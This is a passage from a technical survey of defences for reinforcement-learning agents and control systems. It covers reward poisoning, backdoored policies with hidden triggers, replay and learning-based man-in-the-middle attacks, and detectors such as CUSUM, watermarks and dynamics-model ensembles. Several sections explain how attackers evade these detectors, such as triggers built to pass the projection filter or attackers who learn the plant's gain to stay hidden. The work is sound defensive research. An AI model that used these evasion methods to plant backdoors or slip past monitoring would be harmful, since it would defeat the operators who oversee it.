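The unknown ψ is an occupancy, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. The target policy has occupancy ψ†, and ψ_{s,a} is the occupancy of a policy that differs from the target only by taking action a in state s. A pair (s,a) is tight if that switch lowers the poisoned score by exactly ε†. The constraint plays the same role as p ≥ ½ in the example. The policy with occupancy ψ takes action a in state s with probability ψ(s,a) / Σ_{a′} ψ(s,a′).

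Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's true score is at least its score under the poisoned rewards, which the defender can calculate. They tested the defence on a four-state chain in which a move succeeds 90% of the time. Under the true rewards, the target policy scored −0.42, the defence 0.03 and the best possible policy 0.34, so the defence recovered about 59% of the loss. In the one-state example, the defence halves the loss, and the theory gives a similar factor when actions barely affect which states the agent visits. In other problems, though, the defence can do worse than the target policy under some true rewards consistent with the poisoned ones.

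The defender needs the transition model, because the occupancies depend on it, the complete table of poisoned rewards, and an upper limit on ε†. If the true margin exceeds that limit, the programme returns the target policy and gives no protection. In the example, a defender who expects a margin of at most 0.2 would treat a gap of 0.3 as a real difference in reward. Setting the limit too high does no harm if the rewards were poisoned. But if the true rewards for A and B are 0.45 and 0.55, a cautious defender still mixes them and loses 0.05 in reward. The method never establishes whether an attack took place, and an attacker who knows the limit can exceed it by changing the rewards more.

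### Learning when a limited share of the data is false

Other methods assume nothing about the attacker's aim, only a limit on how much data the attacker can corrupt. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025), the learner receives at each step either the true reward or, with probability ε, any number the attacker chooses. The paper's version of Q-learning estimates each reward by a trimmed mean. It takes an upper and a lower cut-off from half of the samples, clips the other half at these values and averages the result. If one in a hundred of the walker's rewards became 10,000, an ordinary average would be off by about 100. Clipping the rewards to between 0 and 5 would limit the error to 0.05.

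After T samples, the largest error in the learned Q-values is of order 1/√T + √ε, where ε is the level of corruption. More data shrinks only the first term, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid an error of order √ε. Cutting corruption to a quarter therefore only halves the √ε term.

*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) gives the first guarantee for Q-learning when the attacker can falsify both the reward and the next state. The learner collects a long batch of experience before each update, so it can robustly average many samples instead of relying on one. In the earlier bound for falsified rewards alone, the corruption term grew if the agent rarely tried some action. Batching also removes this problem.

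These algorithms never estimate P, but they take ε as an input. The cut-offs in the 2026 version make sense only if ε is below about 8%. The coin-flip assumption also favours the defender, because the attacker can't choose when to corrupt a reward. An attacker who could choose might use the whole budget on one rarely tried action and falsify every reward for it.

Research on exploration measures performance by regret, the reward lost during learning compared with the best policy. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) gives an algorithm whose extra regret from corruption is proportional to C·H·d, where C is the total corruption, H the length of an episode and d the dimension of the problem, and proves that this is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. If C is unknown, the defender chooses how much corruption to tolerate, and tolerating more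 weakens the guarantee. A simple algorithm in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) also loses its guarantee once corruption exceeds an assumed limit, but the paper's main algorithm doesn't need to assume a limit.

*COPA*, by Wu, Li and colleagues, certifies policies trained on data collected in advance when an attacker may have arbitrarily altered some of the trajectories. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) again finds an error of order √ε when the data cover the possible situations unevenly.

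### Removing the trigger from the observation

Someone who downloads a finished policy has no training data to clean. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, leave such a policy unchanged and filter what it sees. The defender runs it for n episodes in a trigger-free environment and takes one state from each. The covariance matrix of these states yields perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, ordered by the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the states along them. The first d directions span the "safe subspace". In operation, the defence projects every observation s onto it:

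s_safe = Σ u_i u_iᵀ s, summed over i = 1, …, d.

The principal-component filter of Mohan and colleagues works in the same way.

If the trigger lies entirely along the deleted directions, the projection removes all of it. Suppose also that the policy's action probabilities change by at most L for each unit of change in the state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value lost is then at most

[ L/(1−γ)² ] · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε,

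where D is the number of readings in a state. The first term is the cost of deleting harmless detail. The second, ε, now stands for the error from estimating the subspace with a finite sample. The required number of clean samples grows in proportion to D/((1−γ)⁴ε²), and with γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1−γ)⁴ alone is 100 million.

The experiments needed far fewer samples. In the game Boxing, the agent reads 32 bytes of the console's memory, and the attacker used one that is always zero in clean play. At most 24 clean samples were enough to restore normal performance. Breakout has 28,224 pixel values per state, and its trigger was six by six pixels. Recovery there took tens of thousands of samples, and the safe subspace had about 20,000 dimensions, so an attacker could still use roughly 70% of all directions. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024)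 exploited this with a Breakout trigger that resembles normal states. The trigger passed through the projection, and the agent's performance did not recover.

### Backdoor defences in 2025 and 2026

Uddin and colleagues measured how far a trigger may overlap with normal data before projection fails. Their network controller takes 160 readings, and its safe subspace has 20 dimensions. They let each attack alter the same readings the policy relies on, and calculated how much of the trigger's length lay outside the safe subspace.

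| Attack | Share of trigger outside the safe subspace | Return recovered by projection | Return recovered by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% | 100% |

The autoencoder had trained only on clean data, so cleaning the observations can work even where a linear projection fails. The main result, full recovery from all four attacks, comes from a different test. That test confined every trigger to the directions the defence deletes, so its design almost guaranteed full recovery.

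Other defences search for the trigger. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) looks for opponent moves that make the agent lose reward, then trains the agent to unlearn its response. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) finds sequences of such moves by Monte-Carlo planning, which tries out many possible continuations, and steers the agent away from them without retraining. *Recover Triggered States* is a model-based defence, because it trains a network to approximate the environment's dynamics. It needs no search, since it replaces triggered states with the clean ones the network predicts.

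Newer attacks make the search harder because a vendor can hide a second, harmful policy behind an if-statement that checks for the trigger, which leaves no learned weakness to find. On backdoors of this sort, *PolicyGuard* measured an AUC of only 0.503 for PolicyCleanse, while its own method reached 0.868 for pixel triggers and 0.878 for triggers made of opponent moves. The method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose output includes a measure of uncertainty, to 20,000 clean episodes. The uncertainty rises when the agent's states and actions differ from those in the clean episodes. The model needs whole episodes, so to score each step as it happens, the detector completes the current episode with endings from stored ones and averages the uncertainty over them.

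An AUC of this size still leaves many false alarms. Against Q-Incept in Pong, *PolicyGuard* caught 75% of triggered steps but also flagged 10% of clean ones, or about 20 false alarms in a clean episode of 200 steps. It withstood one adaptive attacker, who chose harmful actions close enough to normal ones to keep the uncertainty low. The agent did not learn the backdoor until the attacker poisoned more than 40% of the training data, and by then it played noticeably worse without the trigger and the uncertainty had risen again. That test covered only two games and one evasion strategy.

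*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) monitors the policy's action probabilities p_k and computes a drift score, ½ Σ ((p_k − μ_k)/σ_k)², where μ_k and σ_k are the means and standard deviations of those probabilities, estimated from clean runs. After five high scores in a row, it has a 50% chance of replacing the agent's action with the most common action at that time step in clean runs. In Breakout, a backdoor cut the mean reward from 445 to 33, and BehaviorGuard raised it to 518. SHINE, an older method that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy, raised it to 571, but in a timing test it took 6.75 hours, compared with 35 minutes for BehaviorGuard. BehaviorGuard did better against backdoors planted with only small changes to the rewards, reaching 1.09 compared with SHINE's 0.72 on a scale where 1 means clean performance.

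The replacement action depends on the time step, not the state, so the repair makes sense only where episodes unfold similarly. Yu and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work. They also re-tested the projection of Bharti and colleagues in Breakout, where the defended agent scored about 221 with the trigger and 212 without it, less than half of what the undefended agent scored without the trigger. The comparison may be unfair, because Yu and colleagues calibrated the projection on only ten episodes in their timing test.

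### What the defender must already have

Most of the newer backdoor defences need neither the transition model nor retraining. However, they depend on a clean environment, and the recorded data cannot prove that the environment was clean.

| Defence | Transition model | Clean experience | Assumed limit on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banihashem and colleagues | Known | None | Upper limit on the attacker's margin |
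| Maity and Mitra | None | None | Share of corrupted samples |
| Bharti and colleagues | None | 24 samples in Boxing, tens of thousands in Breakout | Trigger outside the safe subspace |
| *Recover Triggered States* | Learned | Data for training the dynamics network | None stated |
| *PolicyGuard* | None | 20,000 episodes | None stated |
| Yu and colleagues | None | 1,000 episodes in the timing test | None stated |

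## How does a detector work when the transition probabilities are known?

Clean training does not protect an agent if an attacker starts to falsify its signals after deployment. The defender then needs to detect the attack soon after it begins. The easiest case to analyse is one where the defender has the transition model P and can calculate how likely each new transition is in normal operation. Statisticians worked out decades ago how to add up this kind of evidence, and their results also show how quickly a detector can react at best.

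### The evidence in one transition

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. Normal operation gives this transition the probability P(s′|s,a), and an action attack φ gives it P_φ(s′|s,a). The detector compares the two with the log-likelihood ratio,

z(s,a,s′) = ln [ P_φ(s′|s,a) / P(s′|s,a) ],

which is positive if the transition is more likely under attack. In the earlier example, the attacker reverses one in ten of the walker's steps left from position 1. Landing on 2 then has probability 0.105 instead of 0.05, so z is about 0.74. Landing on the centre has probability 0.545 instead of 0.60, so z is about −0.10. For the impossible landings on 3 or 4, z is infinite, so a single one proves the attack.

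Russo and Proutiere derive this ratio from the joint probability of the next state and the agent's next action. The agent chooses that action the same way with or without an attack, so its probability cancels out of the ratio. The detector therefore needs P and P_φ but not the agent's policy. Observation attacks don't fit the formula as neatly, because they make the process partially observable.

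### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

The oldest method, which *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) traces to Shewhart, raises an alarm when a single observation looks suspicious enough. This wastes weak evidence. Suppose every step has a common outcome with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1, and an attack changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. A rare outcome then has a z of 1.10 and a common one a z of −0.25. A detector that judged each step on its own would have to raise an alarm at every rare outcome, so without an attack it would raise a false alarm every ten steps on average.

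Adding up the values of z works better, because the sum falls by 0.12 per step on average in normal operation and rises by 0.15 under attack. But a plain sum keeps falling for as long as the system runs normally. After 1,000 clean steps it would stand at about −116, and the attack would need some 760 steps just to bring it back to zero. CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, never lets the sum fall below zero:

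W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + z_n), with an alarm as soon as W_n reaches a threshold b.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, derives the same test in another way. The defender doesn't know when the attack began, so the detector calculates the total evidence for every possible starting time and keeps the largest total. The recursion above computes this largest total while storing only one number.

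### How soon can the alarm come?

Under attack, the average of z per step settles at the information rate,

I = average over visited (s,a) of Σ P_φ(s′|s,a) · ln [ P_φ(s′|s,a) / P(s′|s,a) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′. This is the average KL divergence per step between the attacked and the normal transition probabilities. If the defender tolerates one false alarm every T steps on average, the worst-case expected delay of any detector is, for large T, at least about

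ln(T) / I.

In the example, I = 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.154. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, ln(T) is 9.21 and the delay is about 60 steps. A weaker attack that changes the probabilities to 0.85 and 0.15 has an information rate of about 0.012, so the delay is about 750 steps. It shifts a quarter as much probability but takes more than twelve times as long to detect, because the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift when the shift is small.

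CUSUM reaches this bound. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), Lorden showed in 1971 that a threshold of b = ln(T) keeps false alarms at least T steps apart on average. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for independent observations. In 1998, Lai extended the asymptotic result to dependent data, such as the transitions of an MDP.

The formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms. At a threshold of 9.21, false alarms in the example are much rarer than one in 10,000 steps, so the defender can lower the threshold. With the lower threshold, a standard approximation that treats the sum as a continuous random walk gives delays of about 40 and 300 steps instead of 60 and 750. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing attacks than for predicting the delay in a particular system.

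The bound also fails to predict the detection delay when an attack produces transitions that are impossible in normal operation. The attack on the walker's steps has an infinite information rate, which makes the bound zero, but the detector still has to wait about 50 steps for the first impossible transition. Russo and Proutiere exclude such attacks by assuming that every transition under attack could also occur in normal operation.

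An average of 10,000 steps between false alarms may not satisfy an operator, since there is still about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in any 10,000 steps. For a stricter requirement, Russo and Proutiere give the threshold b = ln(2m/δ), which keeps the probability of a false alarm within m steps to about δ. For a probability of 1% over 10,000 steps, b is 14.5, and the simple formula gives a delay of about 94 steps in the example. The stricter requirement adds little delay because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of m/δ.

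The damage an attack does is a poor guide to how soon it will be detected. In their experiment, a simulated warehouse has to order stock under uncertain demand. Among attacks that reduced the agent's reward by similar amounts, CUSUM took roughly three times as long to detect one designed to lower I as one limited only in how far it could change each order.

The agent's behaviour also affects I, because some actions reveal more than others. If the attacker interferes only with steps to the left, a walker that stays put will never detect the attack. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) uses this in a two-threshold strategy that lets the agent switch to a policy chosen for the KL divergence between the old and new transition models. It finds that rewards are of little use as evidence unless the change affects only the rewards.

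### When the defender doesn't know the attack

CUSUM needs P_φ as well as P, but a defender rarely knows in advance what an attacker will do. A wrong guess can delay detection. The table below estimates the delay by dividing the threshold of 9.21 by the average rise in the sum per step.

| Rare-outcome probability CUSUM expects under attack | True probability 0.30 | True probability 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
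| 0.30 | About 60 steps | Sum falls on average |
| 0.15 | About 113 steps | About 750 steps |

A detector designed for the strong attack treats the weak one as evidence of normal operation, so only a chance run of rare outcomes will trigger it. A detector designed for the weak attack still catches the strong one, but takes almost twice as long as necessary. Designing for too weak an attack is therefore safer than designing for too strong an attack.

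The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test avoids the guess by fitting the attack to the data. For each possible starting time k, it looks for the attack that best explains the transitions since then:

G_n = max over k · max over φ · Σ z_φ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed over t = k, …, n.

Suppose 18 of the last 60 outcomes were rare. The best-fitting probability of a rare outcome is then 0.30, and the test gives these steps a score of 9.22, as high as CUSUM would give them if it had been set up with the attack's transition probabilities.

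But the test also fits attacks to noise. After a single rare outcome, the best explanation is an attack that always produces rare outcomes, which scores ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 instead of 1.10. Four rare outcomes in a row reach the threshold of 9.21, and this happens by chance about once in 11,000 clean steps. Other patterns can also reach it, so false alarms come more often than once in 10,000 steps and the defender has to raise the threshold. This gets worse in large problems, which have more parameters to fit. In the walk, an action attack can have up to 66 free parameters, two for each of the 33 pairs of position and action, and most pairs will seldom occur. The best-fitting attack also changes with the starting time, so a simple recursion can't compute the test statistic. Russo and Proutiere limit the search to a window of recent steps.

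A defender with a short list of plausible attacks can instead run one CUSUM for each and raise an alarm when any of them reaches its threshold. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) notes that this method is asymptotically optimal for a finite list. With ten candidate attacks, a threshold of ln(10 · 10,000) = 11.5 is enough to meet the false alarm requirement. In the example, this raises the simple estimate of the delay only from 60 to 75 steps.

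If no list is available, the detector can estimate the attacked distribution from recent observations. Liang and Veeravalli (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection with Post-Change Density Estimation*, do this for independent observations, without prior samples of the attack. They prove that when false alarms must be very rare, their tests detect the change as quickly, to first order, as a test designed with knowledge of the attacked distribution, provided that distribution is sufficiently smooth.

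None of these tests requires knowing P_φ, but they all still require knowing P, which appears in the denominator of every ratio. Two tests from 2025 for Markov data replace P with an estimate. Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh (2025), in *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels*, learn the estimate from pairs of successive states, and *Sequential Change Detection under Markov Setup with Unknown Pre-change and Post-change Distributions* (2025) uses observed frequencies.

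### Replayed readings and secret watermarks

Control engineers use similar tests to protect industrial plants from man-in-the-middle attacks. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, start with a plant whose state is a single number:

X_{k+1} = a · X_k + U_k + W_k.

Here U_k is the control signal, W_k is random noise with variance σ², and the gain a determines how much of the current state carries over to the next. The equation serves as the transition model. A controller that knows a can subtract a · X_k + U_k from the next reading, and if nobody has tampered with the readings, the remainder is noise with variance σ².

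In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine readings and plays them back while doing something else to the plant. The attacker doesn't need to know a. If the controller always responds to the same reading in the same way, the replayed readings produce the same control signals as they did during the recording. The remainder is then old but genuine noise, and a long recording can pass the test.

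To prevent this, the controller adds a small, secret random signal, called a watermark, to its commands. The recording contains the response to an old watermark, Γ′, while the controller subtracts the current one, Γ, so the remainder becomes W + Γ′ − Γ. Its variance rises from σ² to σ² plus twice the variance of the watermark. If σ² is 1 and the test tolerates a deviation of 0.1, a watermark variance of 0.06 is enough to eventually expose a long replay.

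The same idea works in the walk, where a walker at the centre normally stays put but could secretly order a step left now and then. A replay of normal behaviour would show the walker landing on 2 about one time in twenty, which is impossible after a step left from the centre. Each of these steps lowers the walker's expected return by about 0.26, because it takes an action worth 6.72 instead of one worth 6.98.

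Real watermarks also reduce control performance. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) simulates a plant with two pumps, a valve and a heater. Without a watermark, the controller performed best, but no replays were detected. A randomly chosen watermark detected some replays but made control much worse. An optimised watermark detected more with the same loss of performance, and designing the watermark and controller together improved detection further. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) replaces the added noise with a randomly delayed copy of the estimated state, and reports a comparable or better balance between detection and performance in an example.

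Watermarking normally requires knowing the plant's parameters. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) learns the best watermark and detector without them, but assumes no attack occurs during learning. *On the detection of the presence of malicious components in cyber-physical systems* (2023) extends watermarking to MDPs in which the attacker has hijacked some actuators.

### Attackers who know or learn the system

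A statistical-duplicate attacker knows the plant perfectly and can generate unlimited fake readings with the right statistics. A watermark still works if the attacker cannot see the control signal, because the fake readings don't respond to that signal. *Detection of Man-in-the-Middle Attacks in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2023) calls an attacker who can also see the signal "omniscient and undetectable". A defender can try to keep an attacker from learning this much by using a moving-target defence, which keeps changing part of the system.

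Few attackers start with perfect knowledge. Khojasteh and colleagues therefore study one who sees both the readings and the control signals but has to learn a. The attacker watches for L steps, calculates an estimate â, and then feeds the controller fake readings V:

V_{k+1} = â · V_k + U_k + new noise.

A watermark doesn't help, because the attacker copies it into the fake reading along with the rest of U_k. Only the error in the estimate can reveal the attack. When the controller subtracts a · V_k + U_k, the remainder contains an extra term (â − a) · V_k, which raises its variance to

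σ² + (â − a)² · v,

where v is the mean square of the fake readings.

In the paper's first simulation, a is 1, σ² is 1 and the controller accepts any variance between 0.9 and 1.1. An attacker whose estimate is within about 0.3 of the true gain passes the test, however long the test runs. A longer test can even help such an attacker, because random fluctuations become less likely to push the variance out of the accepted range. An attacker can learn the gain this accurately in a short time. With v close to 1, the paper's lower bound on the attacker's chance of success is about 82% after 50 steps of watching and 98% after 100.

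An attacker who learned for only 8 steps also deceived the controller more often than one who replayed a 20-step recording. But a recording this short repeats the same 20 noise values, and their variance will often fall outside such a narrow range by chance. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about long recordings.

Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020), in *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, replace the variance test with a likelihood ratio test. For the single-number plant, the KL divergence per step is

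C = (â − a)² · v / (2σ²),

and the attacker stays hidden for about ln(1/ε)/C steps if the controller wants error probabilities of order ε. This is the same relation as the CUSUM bound, with C in place of I. If σ² and v are 1, an estimate that is off by 0.1 gives C = 0.005. With ε = 0.0001, the attacker stays hidden for about 1,840 steps, whereas the variance test would never reliably detect an error this small. But the likelihood ratio test needs the attacker's estimate â to calculate the fake readings' probabilities, so it has the same problem as CUSUM. The variance test needs only a and σ².

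Rangi and colleagues also prove that an attacker who wants to stay hidden twice as long has to watch for about twice as long. The error of a typical estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√L, and C depends on the square of that error. By a rough calculation, 100 steps of watching give an error of about 0.1 in this example, which is enough for the attacker to stay hidden for the 1,840 steps.

The controller could try to make it harder for the attacker to learn by adding noise to its commands. In simulations in both papers, stronger noise reduced the attacker's success. Khojasteh and colleagues say this is because noise worsens the attacker's estimate, while Rangi and colleagues say it makes the fake readings larger, which magnifies the effect of the error. The second explanation is more convincing, because the attacker sees the added noise and can learn from the plant's response to it. Khojasteh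 and colleagues also warn that strong noise can speed up learning. For an attacker who uses least squares, the larger readings and the better estimate should roughly cancel out, so relying on added noise alone would be unwise. Khojasteh and colleagues instead prove the benefit of a signal that counteracts the plant's own movement. This signal lowers their upper limit on the attacker's chance of success but worsens control performance.

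That upper limit is loose. In one of their examples, the attacker starts out knowing only that the gain lies between −0.9 and 0.9. The limit is at least 69% even if the attacker learns nothing more, whereas guessing zero would succeed about 37% of the time.

Both papers assume that the controller knows the value of a exactly or almost exactly, on the grounds that engineers have tuned it to the plant for much longer than the attacker has been watching. This is reasonable for an old factory but less so for an agent that has just learned its task by trial and error. Rani and Franceschetti drop the assumption and check the feedback against the agent's Q-function instead. The formula for C also holds only for linear plants, and Rangi and colleagues say that other systems would need their own version.

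### Detectors that keep a library of environments

Many environments change without an attacker, and researchers have built agents that detect these changes and adapt. *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) introduced RL-CD, which assumes that the environment switches between stable "contexts". The agent keeps a model of each context and measures how well each model predicts what is happening. It uses the best one, and starts a new model if none predicts well enough.

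In *Sequential Decision-Making under Non-stationary Environments via Sequential Change-point Detection*, Hadoux, Beynier and Weng (2014) replaced the quality measure with tests from sequential analysis, including CUSUM. They report better results on several problems and fewer parameters to tune. CUSUM works well with a library of models because each stored model is a candidate for the distribution after a change.

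With RL-CD and its successor, the agent learns its models as it goes, so it doesn't need a known transition model. Hadoux and colleagues describe RL-CD as learning a set of contexts that nobody specified in advance, and Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri, in *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, confirm that both methods estimate the transition and reward functions. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) likewise describes a partial model for each context, which the agent can learn with Dyna-Q. Majadas and colleagues object that rival change detectors need "a priori knowledge" of the transitions, but this objection doesn't apply to RL-CD.

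RL-CD is model-based, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020) wrongly calls it "model-free". *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2021) classifies it correctly and adds that RL-CD works only with discrete states and actions, and that its successor works only with discrete states.

Both methods also have a weakness as defences, because they treat a change as a new situation to master. An agent facing a man-in-the-middle attacker could store the attacker's simulation as one more context and learn to perform well in it while the real system approaches failure. To use either method against attacks, a defender would have to raise an alarm whenever the agent starts a new model.

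## What changes when the detector learns the dynamics from data?

RL-CD and its successor need discrete states. For camera images or joint angles, a defender can instead train a neural network on recordings of normal operation and compare its predictions with the observations the agent receives. Because the network makes prediction errors, CUSUM's guarantees, which assume known probabilities, no longer hold.

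### Visual foresight

In 2017, Lin, Liu and colleagues applied this idea to agents that play Atari games from the screen, in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*. At each time step, a network predicts the current frame from the last few frames and the actions the agent took. The policy then processes both the predicted frame x̂ and the frame x that actually arrived, which gives two sets of action probabilities. The detector adds up the differences between them,

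D = Σ |π(a|x̂) − π(a|x)|,

and raises an alarm if D exceeds a threshold. After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted frame.

A predicted frame never matches the real one exactly, and the attacker's changes may be smaller than the prediction errors. Comparing the actions the policy chooses for the two frames avoids this problem, because an attack has to change the action to do immediate harm. The defender must be able to run the policy on frames of their choice, but needs no examples of attacks and doesn't retrain the agent.

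In the walk, suppose the walker was at 2 and ordered a step left, and the attacker reports −1 instead of 1. The most likely position is 1, where the policy steps left, but at −1 it steps right. The policy's action probabilities at the two positions don't overlap, so D reaches its maximum of 2. However, a single prediction ignores the noise in the walk. At the centre the policy orders the walker to stay, so the predicted position is 0, but in 40% of clean steps the walker lands elsewhere and the policy picks a different action. Each of these steps would cause a false alarm, and the walker would then stay off-centre because it acts on the predicted position. The method therefore suits environments such as Atari games, where the next frame is easy to predict.

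Lin and colleagues tested the detector on DQN agents for Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man, and trained a prediction network for each game on a million frames. They used three gradient-based attacks, including FGSM. Each attack altered frames at about half of the time steps and changed pixel values by at most 0.003, which is less than one of 255 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In all five games, the detector compared favourably with three others that judge each frame separately.

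Lin and colleagues counted only attacks that changed the agent's action, arguing that including failed attempts could make the scores unreasonably high. But their rule also suits a detector that can't notice an attack unless the action probabilities change.

After an alarm, acting on the predicted frames kept rewards high even when the attacker struck at a large share of the time steps, but taking random actions did not. When Lin and colleagues ran the Pong detector with versions of the prediction network saved at different stages of training, the more accurate versions detected attacks better. They call their defence "model-agnostic", meaning that it can protect any kind of policy network, but the detector relies entirely on a model of the dynamics.

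Lin and colleagues' attacker knew the policy's parameters but not the defence. They expected an adaptive attacker to struggle. The agent already holds the earlier frames in memory, so the attacker would have to start several steps in advance, which gives the detector more chances to catch the attack. They also knew of no prediction network that an attacker could steer into producing a frame that fools a second network. The second argument is weak because an attacker who has both networks can calculate gradients through them, as with Mohan and colleagues' filters, and use those gradients to choose the earlier frames.

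### Predicting a range of outcomes

To avoid the walker's false alarms, the network has to learn how much the outcome normally varies. Danesh and Fern used a recurrent network called RIQN in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021). It uses the readings so far to generate samples of each sensor's next value. Five of these networks supply eight samples each, and the suspicion score is the average distance between the 40 samples and the actual reading. In each of seven simulated environments, they recorded 10,000 normal episodes and then introduced four kinds of sensor fault and four changes to the dynamics, such as wind or altered gravity.

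RIQN detected sensor faults with an average AUC of about 0.98 or more in six environments, but averaged only 0.78 to 0.87 for changes to the dynamics. Danesh and Fern also report that slow sensor drift was much harder to detect than other faults when the network predicted only one step ahead. That is hard to reconcile with the sensor results, which also use one-step predictions and average 1.00 over all four faults in three environments.

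They used CUSUM to turn scores into alarms. It usually reacted within seven steps, but it raised false alarms at around 10% of clean time steps, which they consider far too many for practical use. CUSUM here sums prediction errors instead of log-likelihood ratios, so a threshold of ln(T) no longer controls the false alarm rate.

Unlike RIQN, the detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) takes the agent's actions into account. It uses five networks, each trained on a different random resample of the recorded transitions. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a mean and a variance for every reading in the next state. The detector draws 200 samples from each network's predicted distribution, calculates the mean squared error between each sample and the actual next state,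 and uses the smallest of the 1,000 errors as its score, so one accurate sample is enough for a transition to pass as normal.

This rule worked better than the more obvious ones. Directly calculating the likelihood of the new state gave a lower AUC on all four test tasks. Measuring how widely the samples spread did much worse, with AUCs of 0.48 to 0.74, perhaps because the networks often make the same confident mistake.

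But the smallest error also discards evidence. In the walk, 1,000 samples would almost certainly include every landing that is possible under the model, so those landings would all score zero. The detector would flag an impossible landing on 3 or 4, but it would miss that landings on 2 had become twice as common. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that with enough samples the smallest error would approach zero even for abnormal transitions. They did not see this happen with 200 samples per network, on states with 5 to 23 readings.

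They recorded 50 episodes per task, or 7,500 to 50,000 transitions, much less data than Lin and colleagues or Danesh and Fern used. They then disturbed the robot by changing its mass, pushing it with a constant force, or scaling, shifting or adding noise to its commands. Minor disturbances changed the original values by about 1%, and severe ones by up to 100%. For comparison, they measured the distance from each new transition to its nearest neighbours in the recorded data, a method that requires no model of the dynamics.

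| Task | Ensemble, severe | Nearest neighbours on (s,a,s′), severe | Nearest neighbours on states only, severe | Ensemble, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Pusher | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Reacher | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

The ensemble's advantage is large on Cartpole and Reacher, small on Pusher and absent on HalfCheetah. On Cartpole, the policy corrected even severe disturbances, so the pole stayed in familiar positions and the disturbance was detectable only from the mismatch between action and result. But the test also put the nearest-neighbour detectors at a disadvantage, because each Cartpole episode begins with a short phase in which the pole settles. States from this phase are rare in the recorded data, so these detectors gave high scores to clean transitions there. Accounting for the starting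 phase might narrow the gap.

These disturbances were not designed as attacks. Altering the agent's commands resembles an action attack, but a constant offset or random noise isn't chosen to do as much damage as possible while leaving little evidence. Haider and colleagues find it acceptable to miss the minor disturbances because they barely reduce the agent's reward, but an attacker would look for small changes that reduce it a lot. Franzmeyer and colleagues later tested the ensemble against attacks designed to be stealthy.

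### Setting the threshold

An operator has to choose a single threshold, usually without examples of attacks. Haider and colleagues tried three rules based on five held-out clean episodes and compared them by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of disturbed transitions caught. With the largest clean score as the threshold, F1 was 0.92 on Cartpole, 0.75 on Pusher and 0.82 on Reacher, but 0.60 on HalfCheetah. Raising the threshold to 1.5 times that score lowered F1 to 0.53 on HalfCheetah and slightly on the other three. Using the average clean score instead of the largest raised F1 to 0.83 on HalfCheetah but lowered it on the other three. They attribute the difference to HalfCheetah's longer episodes, since the largest score grows with the amount of clean data.

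Five episodes are too few for a reliable threshold. If six clean episodes come from the same source, each is equally likely to contain the highest score. A new clean episode therefore has a one in six chance of exceeding the largest score from the first five and causing a false alarm, however long the episodes are. To reduce that chance to 1%, the defender needs 99 clean episodes.

Conformal prediction turns this reasoning into a general method. It works with any suspicion score, however the scores are distributed, as long as new clean data come from the same source as the calibration data. Scores from neighbouring time steps are correlated, so the defender should calibrate on whole episodes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) does this for a detector that scores how consistently a robot behaves, which limits the chance of any false alarm during a successful run.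 *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) similarly adapts conformal prediction to correlated data and adds a fallback controller, so its guarantee also covers the response to an alarm. In simulations of a taxiing aircraft, the system stayed safe with few false alarms.

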